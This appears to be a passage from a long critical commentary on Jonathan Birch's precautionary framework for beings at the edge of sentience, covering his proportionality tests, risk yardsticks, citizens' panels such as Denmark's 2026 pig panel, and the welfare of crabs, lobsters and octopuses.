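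This reply gives a reason for the public to decide, but it also shows that everyday risks are an imperfect guide for the panel. People's willingness to drive is evidence of what they will tolerate for themselves, but much weaker evidence of how much danger they may impose on a creature that gains nothing from the activity.

### Describing a risk without agreed probabilities

To apply the adequacy test, a panel needs to know how much each option would reduce a risk that nobody can measure precisely. Birch recommends two tools for describing the risk.

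The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, developed the first test. Its experts rate their confidence in each claim about risk as very low, low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how far experts agree. An adviser using this system would tell a panel that one option reduces the risk more than another, and say whether her confidence in that claim was high or low.

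The second tool is a probability yardstick, which gives each verbal label a fixed range, so that "unlikely" doesn't mean 5% to one listener and 40% to another. Birch uses an example from the UK government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which British officials have used widely since 2018:

| Label | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
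| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The two tools describe how likely harm is and how confident experts are in that judgement. An expert can have high confidence that harm is unlikely because many good studies agree, or low confidence in the same claim because there is only one small study. Birch wants experts to combine the two tools. For example, an expert might report high confidence that a measure would reduce the chance of harm from likely to remote.

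Birch recommends using some yardstick, but he criticizes this one. He thinks a one-in-twenty chance is not all that remote, and that "likely" covers too wide a range, from barely more likely than not to 75% probable. He also sees no good reason to require a probability of 40% before calling something a "realistic possibility".

The last complaint matters because Birch's definition of a sentience candidate uses the same phrase more loosely. He attaches no number to it there, and a being can be a candidate even if it is unlikely to be sentient. Duffy's median probability that crabs are sentient, about 0.31, would count as "unlikely" on the PHIA yardstick. Panel members who had just learned the yardstick might conclude either that crabs did not qualify as candidates or that experts put the probability above 40%. A panel could avoid this confusion by renaming the 40% to 50% band, for example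 to "roughly even chance".

The yardstick standardises words but does not produce agreement about the probabilities. Duffy's 90% interval for crabs, from 0.08 to 0.85, covers every label from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". An honest adviser would have to report the full range or give one label with low confidence. Neither tool gives the panel a rule for combining a low probability with low confidence.

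A panel can often rank precautions without knowing how likely the being is to be sentient. Suppose a panel is comparing two methods of pain relief for the same animal. The animal is equally likely to be sentient under either method, so that probability doesn't affect which method leaves the smaller risk. Experts could therefore be highly confident that one method is better while having very little idea whether the animal feels anything. The panel needs the probability of sentience only to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

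Experts also make small value judgements when they use these tools, because a probability may fall near the edge of a band or in a gap between bands, and someone has to choose the label. Birch accepts that this is unavoidable, but he thinks it won't dictate the policy, because any panel member can ask an expert why she called something "highly likely". In LSE's *Expert Voices* (2026), he describes his own group's reports as full of language that conveys uncertainty and varying degrees of confidence, and he attributes their authority to that honesty.

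### Reasonable necessity

People who have found an adequate precaution are often tempted to add more measures. Birch illustrates the third test with the EU's 2018 ban on three neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides. Scientists had credibly linked these three to colony collapse in bees. The EU could have banned all neonicotinoids, or even all synthetic pesticides, but policymakers thought this would be excessive for the specific threat they had identified.

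Birch doesn't claim that they were right. The narrow ban may have done too little, and he thinks a citizens' panel might have recommended stronger measures. This test depends on the previous one, because nobody can say that a wider ban goes too far without first deciding whether the narrow ban does enough. That decision depends on how people describe the threat. A ban on three chemicals might be an adequate response to the collapse of bee colonies but a very inadequate one to the harm that pesticides do to insects in general.

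The judges in the Belgian slaughter case were divided between two readings of necessity. Birch's wording favours the stricter one, under which a measure fails if a less intrusive one would achieve the aim. A response must avoid harms and costs beyond those reasonably necessary for adequacy, and must also minimise the necessary ones. If an option with fewer harms and costs is adequate, one with more appears to fail, even if it would reduce the risk further.

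The panel also has to ask whether it can justify the remaining harms and costs to the people who will bear them. Birch thinks that members without specialist training have an advantage here, because the people affected usually lack that training too. If a fisherman or a patient cannot understand a justification, it justifies the burden only to an idealised version of that person.

### Consistency

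Critics of precautionary thinking say it often leads to inconsistent policies. Where this happens, Birch blames poor institutional design, and he proposes that the panel discuss consistency explicitly. He credits Daniel Steel with showing how important consistency is to judgements of proportionality. The kind of consistency that matters varies with the subject. In animal welfare policy, for example, any difference between the protection of vertebrates and invertebrates should rest on evidence, not prejudice. But three kinds apply across many areas of policy.

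The European Commission's conditions for precautionary measures include consistency with similar measures already taken. Birch rejects this as a fundamental requirement because it biases decisions towards existing practice, which is especially unwise when the evidence is changing quickly. He wants experts to tell the panel when an option breaks with precedent, so that members can discuss whether there is a good reason for the break, such as new evidence or a consideration that earlier decision-makers missed.

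The Commission also expects governments to review their measures as new scientific data appear, which narrows the disagreement. Birch also allows a change when the science is the same but the earlier decision overlooked something. This is likely to matter for beings at the edge of sentience. If lawmakers never considered whether an animal could suffer, the lack of past protection is weak evidence about what protection is proportionate now.

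Another kind is consistency among the measures a government proposes at the same time. In the summer of 2020, the UK government's "Eat Out to Help Out" scheme encouraged people to return to indoor restaurants while officials were preparing for a second wave of COVID-19. By September infections were soaring, and the government's scientific advisers recommended a consistent package of measures that did not appear to promote contradictory goals. Saving restaurants and preventing infections may each have been sensible aims, but the measures worked against each other.

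The third kind, which is the one Steel emphasises, concerns the future. A precaution should not create a new threat so serious that people would have reason to undo the precaution. Early in the pandemic, the UK's advisers worried that if the country tried to eliminate the virus completely, a huge wave might follow as soon as it lifted the restrictions or a new variant arrived from abroad. Birch accepts that this risk was real, but he thinks the advisers almost certainly overreacted when they at first treated it as a reason not even to attempt aggressive suppression. They changed their advice when modelling showed the likely effect of their strategy on hospital admissions. A panel should therefore examine the evidence for a new threat as carefully as the evidence for the original one.

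Sometimes both acting and not acting create terrible risks. Sarah Lewis and colleagues argued that the precautionary principle itself favoured keeping schools open, because closure threatened children with lost learning, isolation, abuse and shorter lives. In such a case, Birch recommends looking for a response that is proportionate to both risks. If there isn't one, the panel has to judge which risk is worse. The UK government changed its decision on schools, keeping them open during the November 2020 lockdown but closing them again in January 2021 as the Alpha variant spread.

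### Where the panel weighs excessive cost

A panel applying the four tests never directly asks whether a precaution does too much harm for what it achieves. Yet Birch treats this question as central when he introduces the problem of value conflict. He writes that people must consider whether the reduction in risk justifies the harms that a response imposes, or, informally, "is the cure worse than the disease?"

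An invented example shows why the omission matters. A laboratory carries out research that may cause severe pain to animals that are sentience candidates, and a panel is considering three permissible precautions:

| Option | Remaining chance of severe pain | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler handling | 30% | £100,000 |
| Standard pain relief | 15% | £1 million |
| Improved pain relief | 12% | £50 million |

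If the panel decides that a 15% chance of pain is acceptable, both kinds of pain relief are adequate, but only the standard one passes the reasonable necessity test. If the panel instead considers anything above 5% unacceptable, no option lowers the chance far enough, so adequacy requires the best available reduction, which only the improved pain relief provides. The laboratory would then have to spend an extra £49 million a year to lower the chance of pain by three percentage points. The reasonable necessity test doesn't prevent this, because it excludes only costs beyond what adequacy requires, and here adequacy requires the whole amount.

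The result is more drastic if the options include a ban on the research. A ban would remove the risk from the experiments, so it would be the only adequate option for a panel with a 5% limit, however valuable the research was. If the laboratory could move the work abroad, a ban would leave some risk, but it might still offer the largest reduction and pass for that reason.

Birch mentions a real proposal with this structure, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's call for a moratorium on AI projects whose developers know that they might produce a sentient system. Metzinger's concern is that the new beings might suffer terribly. A moratorium could prevent that suffering, but society would give up potentially massive economic gains. Birch uses it as an example of a conflict in which the two sides have no common measure. Read literally, though, the adequacy test wouldn't require comparing them. If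 the panel considered the risk unacceptable under every milder rule, the moratorium would pass the test regardless of what society gave up.

The wording also fits poorly with Birch's view that people might reasonably do nothing for dust mites, even if the mites became sentience candidates. If no option reduced the risk to an acceptable level, the permissible measure that reduced it most would be adequate by definition, even if it achieved almost nothing at enormous expense. To decide to do nothing, the panel would have to find the existing risk acceptable or reject the measure under another test.

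The panel can most naturally weigh the burden of a precaution when it judges what risk is acceptable. Birch's definition of proportionate steps already includes the strength of the reasons for the activity. He also asks the panel to remember that a shared way of life involves tolerating some risks. People tolerate the dangers of driving largely because they would lose so much by giving it up. In the laboratory example, the panel could accept a 15% chance of pain because the next improvement is so expensive.

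Considering costs at this point also prevents the opposite mistake. Suppose the improved pain relief cost only £10,000 a year more than the standard kind. A panel that had already settled on 15% would have to reject it, because it would add a cost that adequacy didn't require. Most people would think £10,000 a small price for the extra protection. A panel that knew the price beforehand could set the limit at 12%.

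However, on this reading the requirement to achieve the best available reduction would rarely apply to an activity that people could stop. Once the panel had chosen every precaution that was worth its cost, it would either call the remaining risk acceptable or end the activity. Experts may present a cost-benefit analysis while the panel is discussing adequacy, but members aren't asked about cost at that stage, so one panel might consider it and another might ignore it. A panel that reported only that a 15% risk was "acceptable" would conceal how much cost had influenced its decision. Birch objects to experts using hidden weightings of this kind.

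The other tests are less suitable. Permissibility can exclude extreme proposals, such as demolishing London to save the insects that die there. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, raises that possibility. But spending £50 million on pain relief is not immoral in principle, and it might be well worth it if it prevented enough agony. By Birch's own rule, an option that could be proportionate in the right circumstances should pass the first test.

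Someone could instead argue that £49 million is not "reasonably" necessary, because no reasonable person would consider it necessary for three percentage points. The panel's duty to justify costs to those affected gives this argument some support. But the condition still concerns the costs of achieving adequacy, and the panel has already decided what adequacy requires when it applies the condition. Birch also criticises Banner's principle for depending on what is "reasonably possible", so he has reason not to rely so heavily on the same word.

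Under the consistency test, a panel weighs one harm against another when a precaution creates a grave new risk, as Lewis and colleagues thought school closures did. An expensive drug may create no such risk, but the panel could ask whether society spends similar amounts on comparable risks. A large difference would be a reason to reconsider, though society might be spending too little on those other risks. There may also be no comparable risk.

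Read literally, an excessively costly precaution can pass the tests. Birch could answer that the tests are a procedure for discussion, not a decision rule. He expects people to raise the harms of school closures at every stage, and the panel still has to discuss and vote on its final recommendations after the fourth test. A sensible panel could reject the £50 million option at that point, but it would have no test to guide it, and the procedure would have just classed the option as proportionate.

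European courts avoid this difficulty by balancing burden against benefit in a separate final step. A court could find that the improved pain relief was necessary to achieve a government's aim and still reject it because the burden was out of proportion to the gain. Birch could add a similar step to his procedure by having the panel ask last whether a precaution would do more harm than good. Members would then have to defend the trade-off openly. The drawback for animals is that an industry would get another chance to defeat a precaution the panel had already found necessary.

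Birch did refer to cost in an earlier version of his proposal, the precautionary principle for animals. In a 2017 reply to commentators, he clarified that legislation should include "cost-effective measures" to protect animals that met his standard of evidence. This does not fully solve the problem, because a measure can be cost-effective in two senses. It can be the cheapest way to achieve a result, which the reasonable necessity test already covers, or the result can be worth the money.

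Commenting on that earlier principle in *Precaution, proportionality and proper commitments*, Klein (2017) asked how law should incorporate proportionality. Following Steel, he treated precaution as a meta-norm, and he expected laws based on it to be less fine-grained than people would hope. In *Against the precautionary approach to moral status*, Żuradzki (2021) criticised writers on laboratory-made substitutes for human brains for neglecting the harm of attributing too much moral status. In his 2026 commentary on Birch's book, he also asked how the framework generates different recommendations in different cases. Both writers address how to set the level of precaution, but neither objects specifically to the missing balancing step.

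That objection does not seem to have appeared in print in this form. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong come closest. They argue that the practical force of Birch's principles may depend entirely on standards of proportionality that are "undertheorized and left to committee". They also find it unclear whether he favours precaution in a strict sense, which they distinguish from multiplying harms by their probabilities. Giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is justified by expected value alone, because the expected loss is 10. Giving up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 is strictly precautionary, because the expected loss is only 5. A literal reading of the adequacy test goes further when no option reaches an acceptable level of risk, since it sets no limit on what people should give up for the best available reduction.

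Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that the total cost of attempts to prevent suffering might be too high, even if each attempt is proportionate by itself. A laboratory might be able to afford any one of ten precautions but not all ten. Panels that considered each risk separately could approve all ten precautions, and the laboratory would then have to decide which to leave out.

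## Letting a panel of citizens make the judgement

The citizens' panel that applies the PARC tests would ideally have about 150 members. A separate panel of experts would decide whether an animal is a sentience candidate, because that requires people who can assess the scientific evidence. The citizens would decide which precautions are proportionate, since Birch denies that experts have any special authority to weigh suffering against jobs, knowledge or freedom on everyone else's behalf.

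### Elections and referendums

Birch thinks parliaments need help judging whether precautions are proportionate. Following the political philosopher Philip Pettit, he says elected politicians offer responsive representation, meaning that they answer to voters and have a reason to respond to their concerns. This suits them to making laws, but Birch thinks it works badly for questions of proportionality. Election campaigns concentrate on taxes, spending and other policies with immediate effects. Voters choose between whole bundles of policies, so hardly anyone examines a candidate's views on an issue like stunning crabs. Parties also have a strong incentive to put voters ahead of beings who can't vote.

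Denmark's election in March 2026, the subject of Payne's *How Denmark's 'Pig Election' Rewrote Factory Farm Politics* (2026), is a counterexample to Birch's claim about campaigns. *Danimarca*, an Italian report by EFA News that is hostile to the outcome, describes pig welfare and pollution from pig farms as central to the campaign. The prime minister then replaced the agriculture ministry with one for nature and animal welfare. In September the government banned new or expanded conventional pig production, as Sandin (2026) reports in *Danmark inför "svinestop"*. Voters can evidently care about farm animals when the industry is large and its pollution affects them. An insect farm or a dish of human brain tissue is much less likely to become an election issue, so Birch's claim still holds for most cases at the edge of sentience.

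A referendum would also take the question away from political parties and give the result a mandate from the whole electorate. But voters would need to learn about the evidence and discuss it with one another, which rarely happens on a national scale. Evidence about sentience keeps changing, so a country would have to hold the vote repeatedly. Birch therefore reserves referendums for exceptional cases. He suspects that extending welfare protection to AI may eventually be one, because the social consequences would be so large.

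### Six days of deliberation

Birch sets out a procedure that would take about six days if the panel spent one day on each PARC test:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the meeting | Organisers publish a shortlist of feasible options, consult openly on it and finalise it. They choose about 150 people by stratified random sampling. |
| Day 1 | Experts explain the risk. The panel decides whether to co-opt members to represent affected groups, then hears from scientists, lawyers, ethicists and stakeholders. |
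| Days 2 to 5 | The panel applies one test a day, deliberating and voting on each. |
| Day 6 | The panel discusses and votes on final recommendations, which a secretariat drafts. |

In stratified sampling, organisers divide the population by characteristics such as age and region and draw people from each part, so that the panel resembles the country. On a typical test day, experts first present the relevant facts, then stay to answer questions. The citizens spend most of the day on the value question. Organisers encourage them not to defer to the experts on that question, and encourage the experts not to share their own views on it. Panel members may need brief training in the idea of risk, at about the level of filling in a risk assessment form, but they need no detailed science or mathematics.

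The figure of 150 is a compromise. People deliberate best in groups of 10 to 25, while polling companies usually want at least 1,000 people before they trust a sample. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed a minimum of 150 for citizens' assemblies, and Alexander Guerrero first suggested 300 and later 450. Suppose that 55% of the public would support a precaution if everyone had the chance to deliberate. A perfectly random panel of 150 would fail to produce a majority for it about 13% of the time, compared with about 5% for a panel of 300 and 2% for one of 450. A panel of 150 is therefore reliable when opinion is lopsided but much less so when it is close.

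The panel hears evidence together, splits into groups of 10 to 25 to deliberate, and reassembles to vote. This combines a large sample with small discussions, but it can leave most groups without anyone from an affected minority. If a panel of 150 splits into ten groups and only two panel members belong to the minority, at least eight groups will have no minority member. A minority that makes up 1% of the population has a 22% chance of having no member on a randomly chosen panel of that size.

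Birch considers letting such minorities send witnesses but is uneasy about it, because a witness could fairly object that she is more than a source of information and should have a vote. He proposes instead that the panel co-opt enough new members to put one in every discussion group. He adapts this from the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane, who suggested using citizens' panels to choose the members of other panels that would decide questions about animals. Because the panel chooses the new members itself, organisers can't impose representatives on it.

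### How much power the panel has

Birch proposes that citizens' panels make recommendations, which elected representatives could implement, amend or overturn. He thinks it would be a mistake to give panels the power to make laws, as some theorists want to do. He argues that representatives would normally have good reason to follow a panel's recommendations, because the panel has spent several days on these questions and parliaments lack the incentive to give them sustained attention.

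The exception is a recommendation that conflicts with a core policy that the government was elected on. Birch imagines a panel that calls for a moratorium on AI when voters have just elected a government committed to investing in it. Society would then be too divided for a panel to resolve the matter, and a referendum would be justified as a last resort. Ministers could abuse this exception by claiming that a recommendation they dislike conflicts with a core policy. An explicit manifesto pledge would be a clearer test than the government's own description of its priorities.

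### Whether citizens echo the experts

Birch at first suspected that panels might be a form of "expertise laundering", in which experts present their opinions to the public and get them back as the will of the people. He changed his mind after answering participants' questions in two public dialogues on editing the DNA of farmed animals.

The first dialogue took place in June and July 2021, when 42 people from across the UK attended three online workshops, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in *Public dialogue* (2021). The second involved 80 people between May and July 2022, according to *Public dialogue on genome editing and farmed animals* (2022). Basis Social, the consultancy that ran both dialogues, reports in *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publish Public Dialogue on the Genomic Editing* that these participants met in four weekend workshops. The organisers set out to explore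 people's views and values, which is a less specific task than using four tests to choose a policy.

Birch reports that participants deferred to the experts on science but disagreed with them on many questions of value. Participants saw that editing animals to resist disease, a favourite example of the technology's benefits, might also entrench intensive farming by letting farmers keep animals in conditions that would otherwise make them ill. They also asked whether corporations would gain more than consumers or animals.

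Birch was one of the experts, so his account is not independent, but the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' own findings support it. Advocates of a new technology often try to reassure people by presenting it as an extension of something familiar. But participants in the 2021 dialogue were worried when they heard genome editing presented as an extension of selective breeding. They feared that producers would benefit at the expense of animal welfare, and selective breeding reminded them how that could happen. People who were only repeating what they had heard would not have responded this way.

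For wider evidence, Birch cites the political scientist James Fishkin's 2018 work on trials of deliberation, which he reads as showing that citizens do not simply follow charismatic experts. Surveys before and after a panel can show that people changed their minds, but not whether they reasoned their way to the new view or deferred to a speaker. A stronger test would give similar panels the same facts but different speakers, then check whether the verdicts followed the speakers' opinions. Repeating a panel with different members would also show how much its verdict depends on who takes part. This is worth checking because Plous and Herzog found that American research committees agreed no more often than chance. There is therefore some evidence for the reply to the charge of laundering, but most of it comes from discussions less demanding than the one Birch proposes.

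### A panel on Danish pigs

Denmark has come closer to that proposal. In a 2024 animal welfare agreement, a broad majority in its parliament decided to convene a citizens' panel. The fullest English account is *Fewer pigs, more space*, by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more public participation. Organisers invited 10,012 randomly selected adults in autumn 2025, and 491 expressed interest. They drew 36 of these by lot to reflect the population in age, gender and region, and 31 took part regularly.

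The members met for about 32 hours between January and April 2026, over two full weekends and three online evenings, as EPTA's *Citizen's panel on animal welfare* records. They heard from scientists, pig farmers and animal welfare organisations, and wrote their recommendations themselves. In September they presented 33 measures to parliament. Among other things, they wanted:

- at least 1.3 square metres indoors and 2.4 outdoors for every pig, at once in new barns and by 2040 in existing ones
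- an end to confining sows and to routinely docking piglets' tails
- more frequent inspections and much heavier penalties
- an end to exports of live pigs

They thought it would be right to cut conventional farming by 95% if it did not change. These are drastic demands in a country whose pig exports were worth 36.9 billion kroner (about €5 billion) in 2025, and whose industry association attributes 33,300 jobs to pig production.

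On average, 97% of members approved each measure, which is about one vote against in a group of 31. Members could publish a minority opinion, but none did. Mehr Demokratie presents this as remarkable unity, and it may show that people of different outlooks can agree once they know how pigs live. It may also reflect who volunteered. Fewer than 5% of those invited expressed interest, and people who care about animals were probably more likely to do so. Balancing the panel by age, gender and region doesn't correct for that. Organisers could also ask volunteers how they feel about farming and balance the panel on their answers.

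The chair of the pig producers' association attacked the panel's competence, complaining that its members had never visited a pig farm (Wolfenberg 2026, *Svineformand kritiserer borgerpanel*). Birch's general reply to such complaints is that citizens needn't judge the science. They contribute knowledge of their own experiences, needs and values, and he quotes the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who wrote that "only the sufferer knows his sufferings". This is a good reason to let citizens weigh burdens on people, but it doesn't help them weigh the suffering of pigs. A farm visit would have been cheap to arrange and might have taught members something about that suffering that a talk could not.

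Three academics who accompanied the Danish panel judged that it had received balanced information, but the organisers recommended more time and a broader range of information for future panels. The members had 32 hours, including the talks, for 33 measures, which is less than an hour for each.

Two later disputes were about matters on which Birch would have experts advise the panel before it voted. The farming paper that published Bønløkke's (2026) report, *Borgerpanel vil skære i griseproduktionen og stoppe eksporten inden fem år*, also carried the producers' argument that EU rules on the free movement of goods prevent Denmark from stopping live exports. A lawyer could have addressed this at the first PARC test. Lars Aagaard, who chairs the parliamentary committee that received the recommendations, called some of them "pretty radical and categorical" and said they lacked an assessment of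 their economic effects.

That assessment is now coming after the panel has finished. In October 2026, Denmark's ministry for nature and animal welfare announced a group of three experts in *Tre eksperter skal klæde grisefireparten på* (2026). The experts will describe possible measures and their consequences for business, employment and animals before six months of planned talks on reforming the industry. The panel's recommendations are supposed to feed into those talks, but its members will not be able to revise them in light of what the experts find.

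The government has promised to tell members within six months what has happened to their proposals and to review progress after two years, but it doesn't have to adopt any of the proposals. The September ban on expanding conventional production is weak evidence of the panel's influence, although it came three weeks after the presentation. The election had already made pigs a political issue, and Joop's *In Denemarken kan het wél* describes the ban as a temporary measure to stop the conventional industry growing while the reform talks continue.

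### Who decides what the panel can choose

Birch's shortlist gives power to whoever writes it. He illustrates the danger with Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly that considered in 2020 how the country should reach net zero emissions. Experts drew up a few moderate proposals in each policy area, and the members discussed and voted on them. As far as Birch can tell, the members never saw the Green Party's plan, which combined a carbon tax of £500 a tonne by 2030 with a universal basic income and a reform of the monetary system.

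Broader options would not have solved the problem. The assembly voted 99% in favour of forests and better forest management, but every party at the 2019 election also supported them. The Conservatives proposed planting 30 million trees a year and Labour 100 million, and the vote did not show which was right. Options have to be detailed to guide policy, and a panel that meets for a few days can consider only a small number of them, so someone must choose them in advance.

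Birch's remedy is to publish the shortlist well before the panel meets and give stakeholders a way to force feasible options onto it. This would probably have brought the Green Party's plan before the assembly, unless someone had ruled it unfeasible. The remedy therefore depends heavily on who decides what is feasible. The Nuffield Council's expert report, *Genome editing and farmed animal breeding* (2021), came out soon after the first public dialogue. Birch criticises it for repeatedly calling intensive farming "entrenched" and treating this as a reason to adapt animals to their conditions instead of changing the conditions. He thinks the public is better placed to judge what society can change. If he is right, experts shouldn't have the last word on which options are feasible, and the panel should at least be able to see the rejected options and restore one.

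The Danish panel avoided the menu problem because its members wrote their own proposals. The drawback was that nobody had estimated the proposals' cost or checked them for legal obstacles before the vote. A panel could get the benefits of both methods by meeting twice, first to draft options and then, after experts had examined those options, to apply the tests. This would take longer, but it would reduce the influence of the secretariat that drafts the final recommendations in Birch's procedure.

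Organisers also influence a panel through their choice of speakers. The Norwegian research project GoodAnimal asked citizens from six municipalities how to achieve the best possible welfare for farm animals (Ruralis, *Citizens’ recommendations on how to improve animal welfare*, 2024). According to the organisers' account, *Innbyggermedvirkning* (2024), the speakers at one session were a vet from Animalia, which advises the meat industry; a farmer who sat on the board of the meat producer Nortura; and a sociologist from the project. The animal rights group NOAH was also due to speak but withdrew because of illness. The members still adopted the principle that animal welfare means welfare from the animal's perspective. They wrote the recommendations themselves and recorded disagreements in footnotes.

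Experts also decide which beings are sentience candidates. That decision is partly a value judgement, and open consultation does not affect it. Stakeholders can add a precaution to the shortlist, but he describes no equivalent way for them to put an overlooked animal before a panel. If the experts decide an animal is not a candidate, the public does not get to discuss it.

### Lafont's objection

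The philosopher Cristina Lafont doubts that the rest of the public should accept a panel's verdict, even if the panel works perfectly. She objects to what Birch calls uncomprehending deference, the norm that citizens should go along with decisions without understanding or accepting the reasons for them. This is plainly undemocratic when a small elite makes the decisions. Lafont argues that it is still undemocratic when a random sample of citizens makes them, because people outside the panel have not heard the same evidence or taken part in the discussion.

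In one of Lafont's examples, a panel studies a proposal to make veganism compulsory and comes to support it, while most of the public remains opposed. If the government imposes the law, it overrides the people. If it holds a referendum or a parliamentary vote, people and politicians will act on the public's actual opinions, and the panel will have achieved little. Lafont also denies that they ought to follow the panel instead. The panel may have been narrowly divided, and a voter who agrees with the losing side has no duty to vote against her own view just because a sample of the population outvoted that side.

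Birch finds the objection powerful but thinks much of its force comes from such a radical example. His panels would start from an existing agreement that people should take proportionate steps to avoid causing suffering to sentience candidates, and would work out only which steps are proportionate. He also asks only elected representatives to defer, and only when the recommendation fits their core commitments. Landemore is more enthusiastic about citizens' assemblies, but she also accepts that they should not take momentous decisions alone and need some later authorisation.

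The Danish panel makes the first part of this reply less reassuring, because it shows that a modest starting point can lead to far-reaching proposals. Most Danes presumably agree that farmers should treat pigs well, but members who started from animal welfare went on to propose ending live exports and, in some circumstances, most conventional production. The public therefore relies on the second part for protection, the power of elected politicians to say no. The Danish government has kept that power, and Lafont would probably expect it to respond more to voters and industry than to 31 citizens.

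A panel could reduce uncomprehending deference by publishing its reasons, the evidence it found persuasive and any minority opinion. People outside the panel could then accept the verdict because the argument convinced them, or reject it and explain why, though this only works for people who read the reasons. Birch's claim that politicians would have good reason to follow a panel is plausible given their incentives, but he is mostly hoping that the wider public will have confidence in the result.

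### Speaking for beings who cannot take part

A panel of humans may favour humans for the same reason that Birch thinks political parties do. Its members eat meat, use medicines and pay taxes, and no other animals sit on it. Birch's main safeguard is co-option, which means bringing in people to represent those who can't attend. Relatives could represent patients with disorders of consciousness, as could people who have recovered, such as Kate Bainbridge. Birch expects a panel would very probably agree to include them in every discussion group. It could also co-opt people to represent the interests of animals or, in future, of AI systems.

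The panel could also refuse to expand. Birch accepts that this leaves the process centred on humans, but argues that the public will have more confidence in an expansion the panel chooses than in one organisers force on it. For now, he sees no realistic alternative to starting with a society of humans. His argument is about legitimacy, and it does not ensure that anyone will represent the animals.

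Co-opting advocates also has a drawback. Suppose 150 randomly chosen members would reject a precaution by 78 votes to 72. If they first co-opt ten animal advocates who all support it, it passes by 82 to 78. The advocates are 6% of the panel, but they reverse a decision meant to reflect what the public would think after deliberating. An industry could also ask for seats, since Birch wants its interests represented. Publishing the votes of original and co-opted members separately would let parliament see when co-opted members had changed the result.

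A representative also does not know what it is like to be the animal she represents. Birch replies that experts are just as ignorant of this, so it is no reason to exclude the public. He is right, but the panel still relies on the people who are best at interpreting the animal's behaviour, and they are usually experts.

Some evidence suggests that human panels take animals seriously. In 2025 the RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, funded an assembly of 44 randomly selected people from England and Wales, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation. The assembly proposed a body to regulate pet ownership and breeding. It also wanted meat packaging to carry codes linking to pictures of the animals' conditions, like the warnings on cigarette packets, the RSPCA reports in *Citizens' Assembly urges UK Government to act on animal welfare pledges* (2025). One member,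 McKeown, writes in *Why I'm telling government it's time to walk the walk* that he thought about animal welfare more in his daily life afterwards.

Together with the Danish and Norwegian panels, this shows that people do not automatically neglect beings who can't vote. But a charity that campaigns for animals paid for the British assembly, and all these panels dealt largely with animals that most people already believe can suffer. They provide little evidence about how a panel would treat crabs or insects, where members would have to make real sacrifices to avoid suffering that might not exist. Birch hopes that citizens will extend their concern that far, but no panel has yet tested this.

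### Smaller panels and imaginary ones

A government might take decades to convene a panel on a particular animal, and Birch does not want everyone else to wait. A university, research funder or independent ethics body could convene its own panel on, for example, research with neural organoids, and use the advice to write its internal rules. He calls this a slight scaling up of the Nuffield dialogues, although the larger one had about half as many people as he recommends.

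Organisations that run their own panels also choose the question, and often have an interest in the answer. The RSPCA held its assembly as part of a campaign for a "new social contract" in which people would treat animals as sentient beings instead of commodities. A seafood company would presumably frame the issue differently. Open consultation on the options is therefore at least as important for a private panel as for a public one. Ideally, an outside body should also choose the members and speakers, as the independent organisers did in Denmark.

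Bodies that can't afford a panel could apply the PARC tests in a small committee with some lay members. UK research establishments already have animal welfare and ethical review bodies, many of which include people without scientific training. Lay members have told Birch that they sometimes feel marginalised by the experts and unsure of their role. The tests would give them questions they can answer as well as anyone, such as whether a laboratory can justify a burden to the people who bear it. But one or two lay members can't represent the public's values, so the committee would have better discussions but not a panel's authority.

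The head of a laboratory, the chief executive of a technology company or a chef writing rules for a kitchen may have to decide alone and quickly, without a panel. Birch suggests that they ask themselves whether they could justify their decision to an inclusive panel. He regards this as a poor substitute, to be used only when there isn't the time or money for anything better. Some work by the philosopher Philip Kitcher appears to disagree, treating a decision as good enough if it matches what an ideal discussion would have concluded. Birch argues that only real conversations can guard against experts imposing their values, since a chef who imagines a panel of 150 citizens also has to imagine their replies. The chef would get a better check by asking a few customers and a marine biologist.

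## Boiled crabs, farmed octopuses and farmed insects: three cases judged

Birch would ban boiling crabs and lobsters alive without stunning them first, ban octopus farming, and allow insect farming under licence. He offers these as proposals that any citizen could make. No citizens' panel has yet applied the PARC tests to these cases, but he believes his proposals would stand a good chance of passing. He says that if a panel decided after full deliberation that people may torture octopuses without limit, he would have to respect that decision as public policy, though he would not live by it himself.

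### How strong the evidence of sentience is

The case for protecting crabs and lobsters owes much to a report for the UK government, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, in which Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) assessed more than 300 studies against eight criteria. The first four are nerve cells that detect damage, brain regions that integrate information, connections between the two, and responses that a painkiller or local anaesthetic changes. The other four concern behaviour: weighing a threat against a reward, protecting an injury in flexible ways, learning by association, and seeking out pain relief when injured.

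The team stated how confident it was that each group of animals met each criterion, then graded the evidence by counting the criteria that a group met with high or very high confidence:

| Animals | Criteria met | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Penaeid shrimps, which include most farmed prawns | 1 | Below the lowest grade |

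A low count mostly reflects a lack of research, since the team never had high confidence that a group failed a criterion. The team recommended that the law protect all cephalopods and decapods, arguing that it already protects all vertebrates because of studies on a few species, such as laboratory rats. Parliament followed this advice in the 2022 Act. Birch's later book is more cautious about penaeid shrimps, which it classes as investigation priorities. Some scientists still dispute whether any of these animals are sentient.

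### What happens in boiling water

Cooks commonly drop crabs and lobsters into boiling water alive. In *Electrophysiological Investigation of Different Methods of Anesthesia in Lobster and Crayfish*, Fregin and Bickmeyer (2016) measured how long lobsters' nervous systems keep working in the water. They implanted electrodes around the nerve cords, sent an electric pulse to the antennae every 15 seconds, and recorded until the signals stopped. The signals lasted 155 seconds on average in five adults of about 635 grams each, and 47 seconds in five juveniles of about 23 grams. The lobsters stopped moving when they entered the water, so a cook would have seen no sign of this activity.

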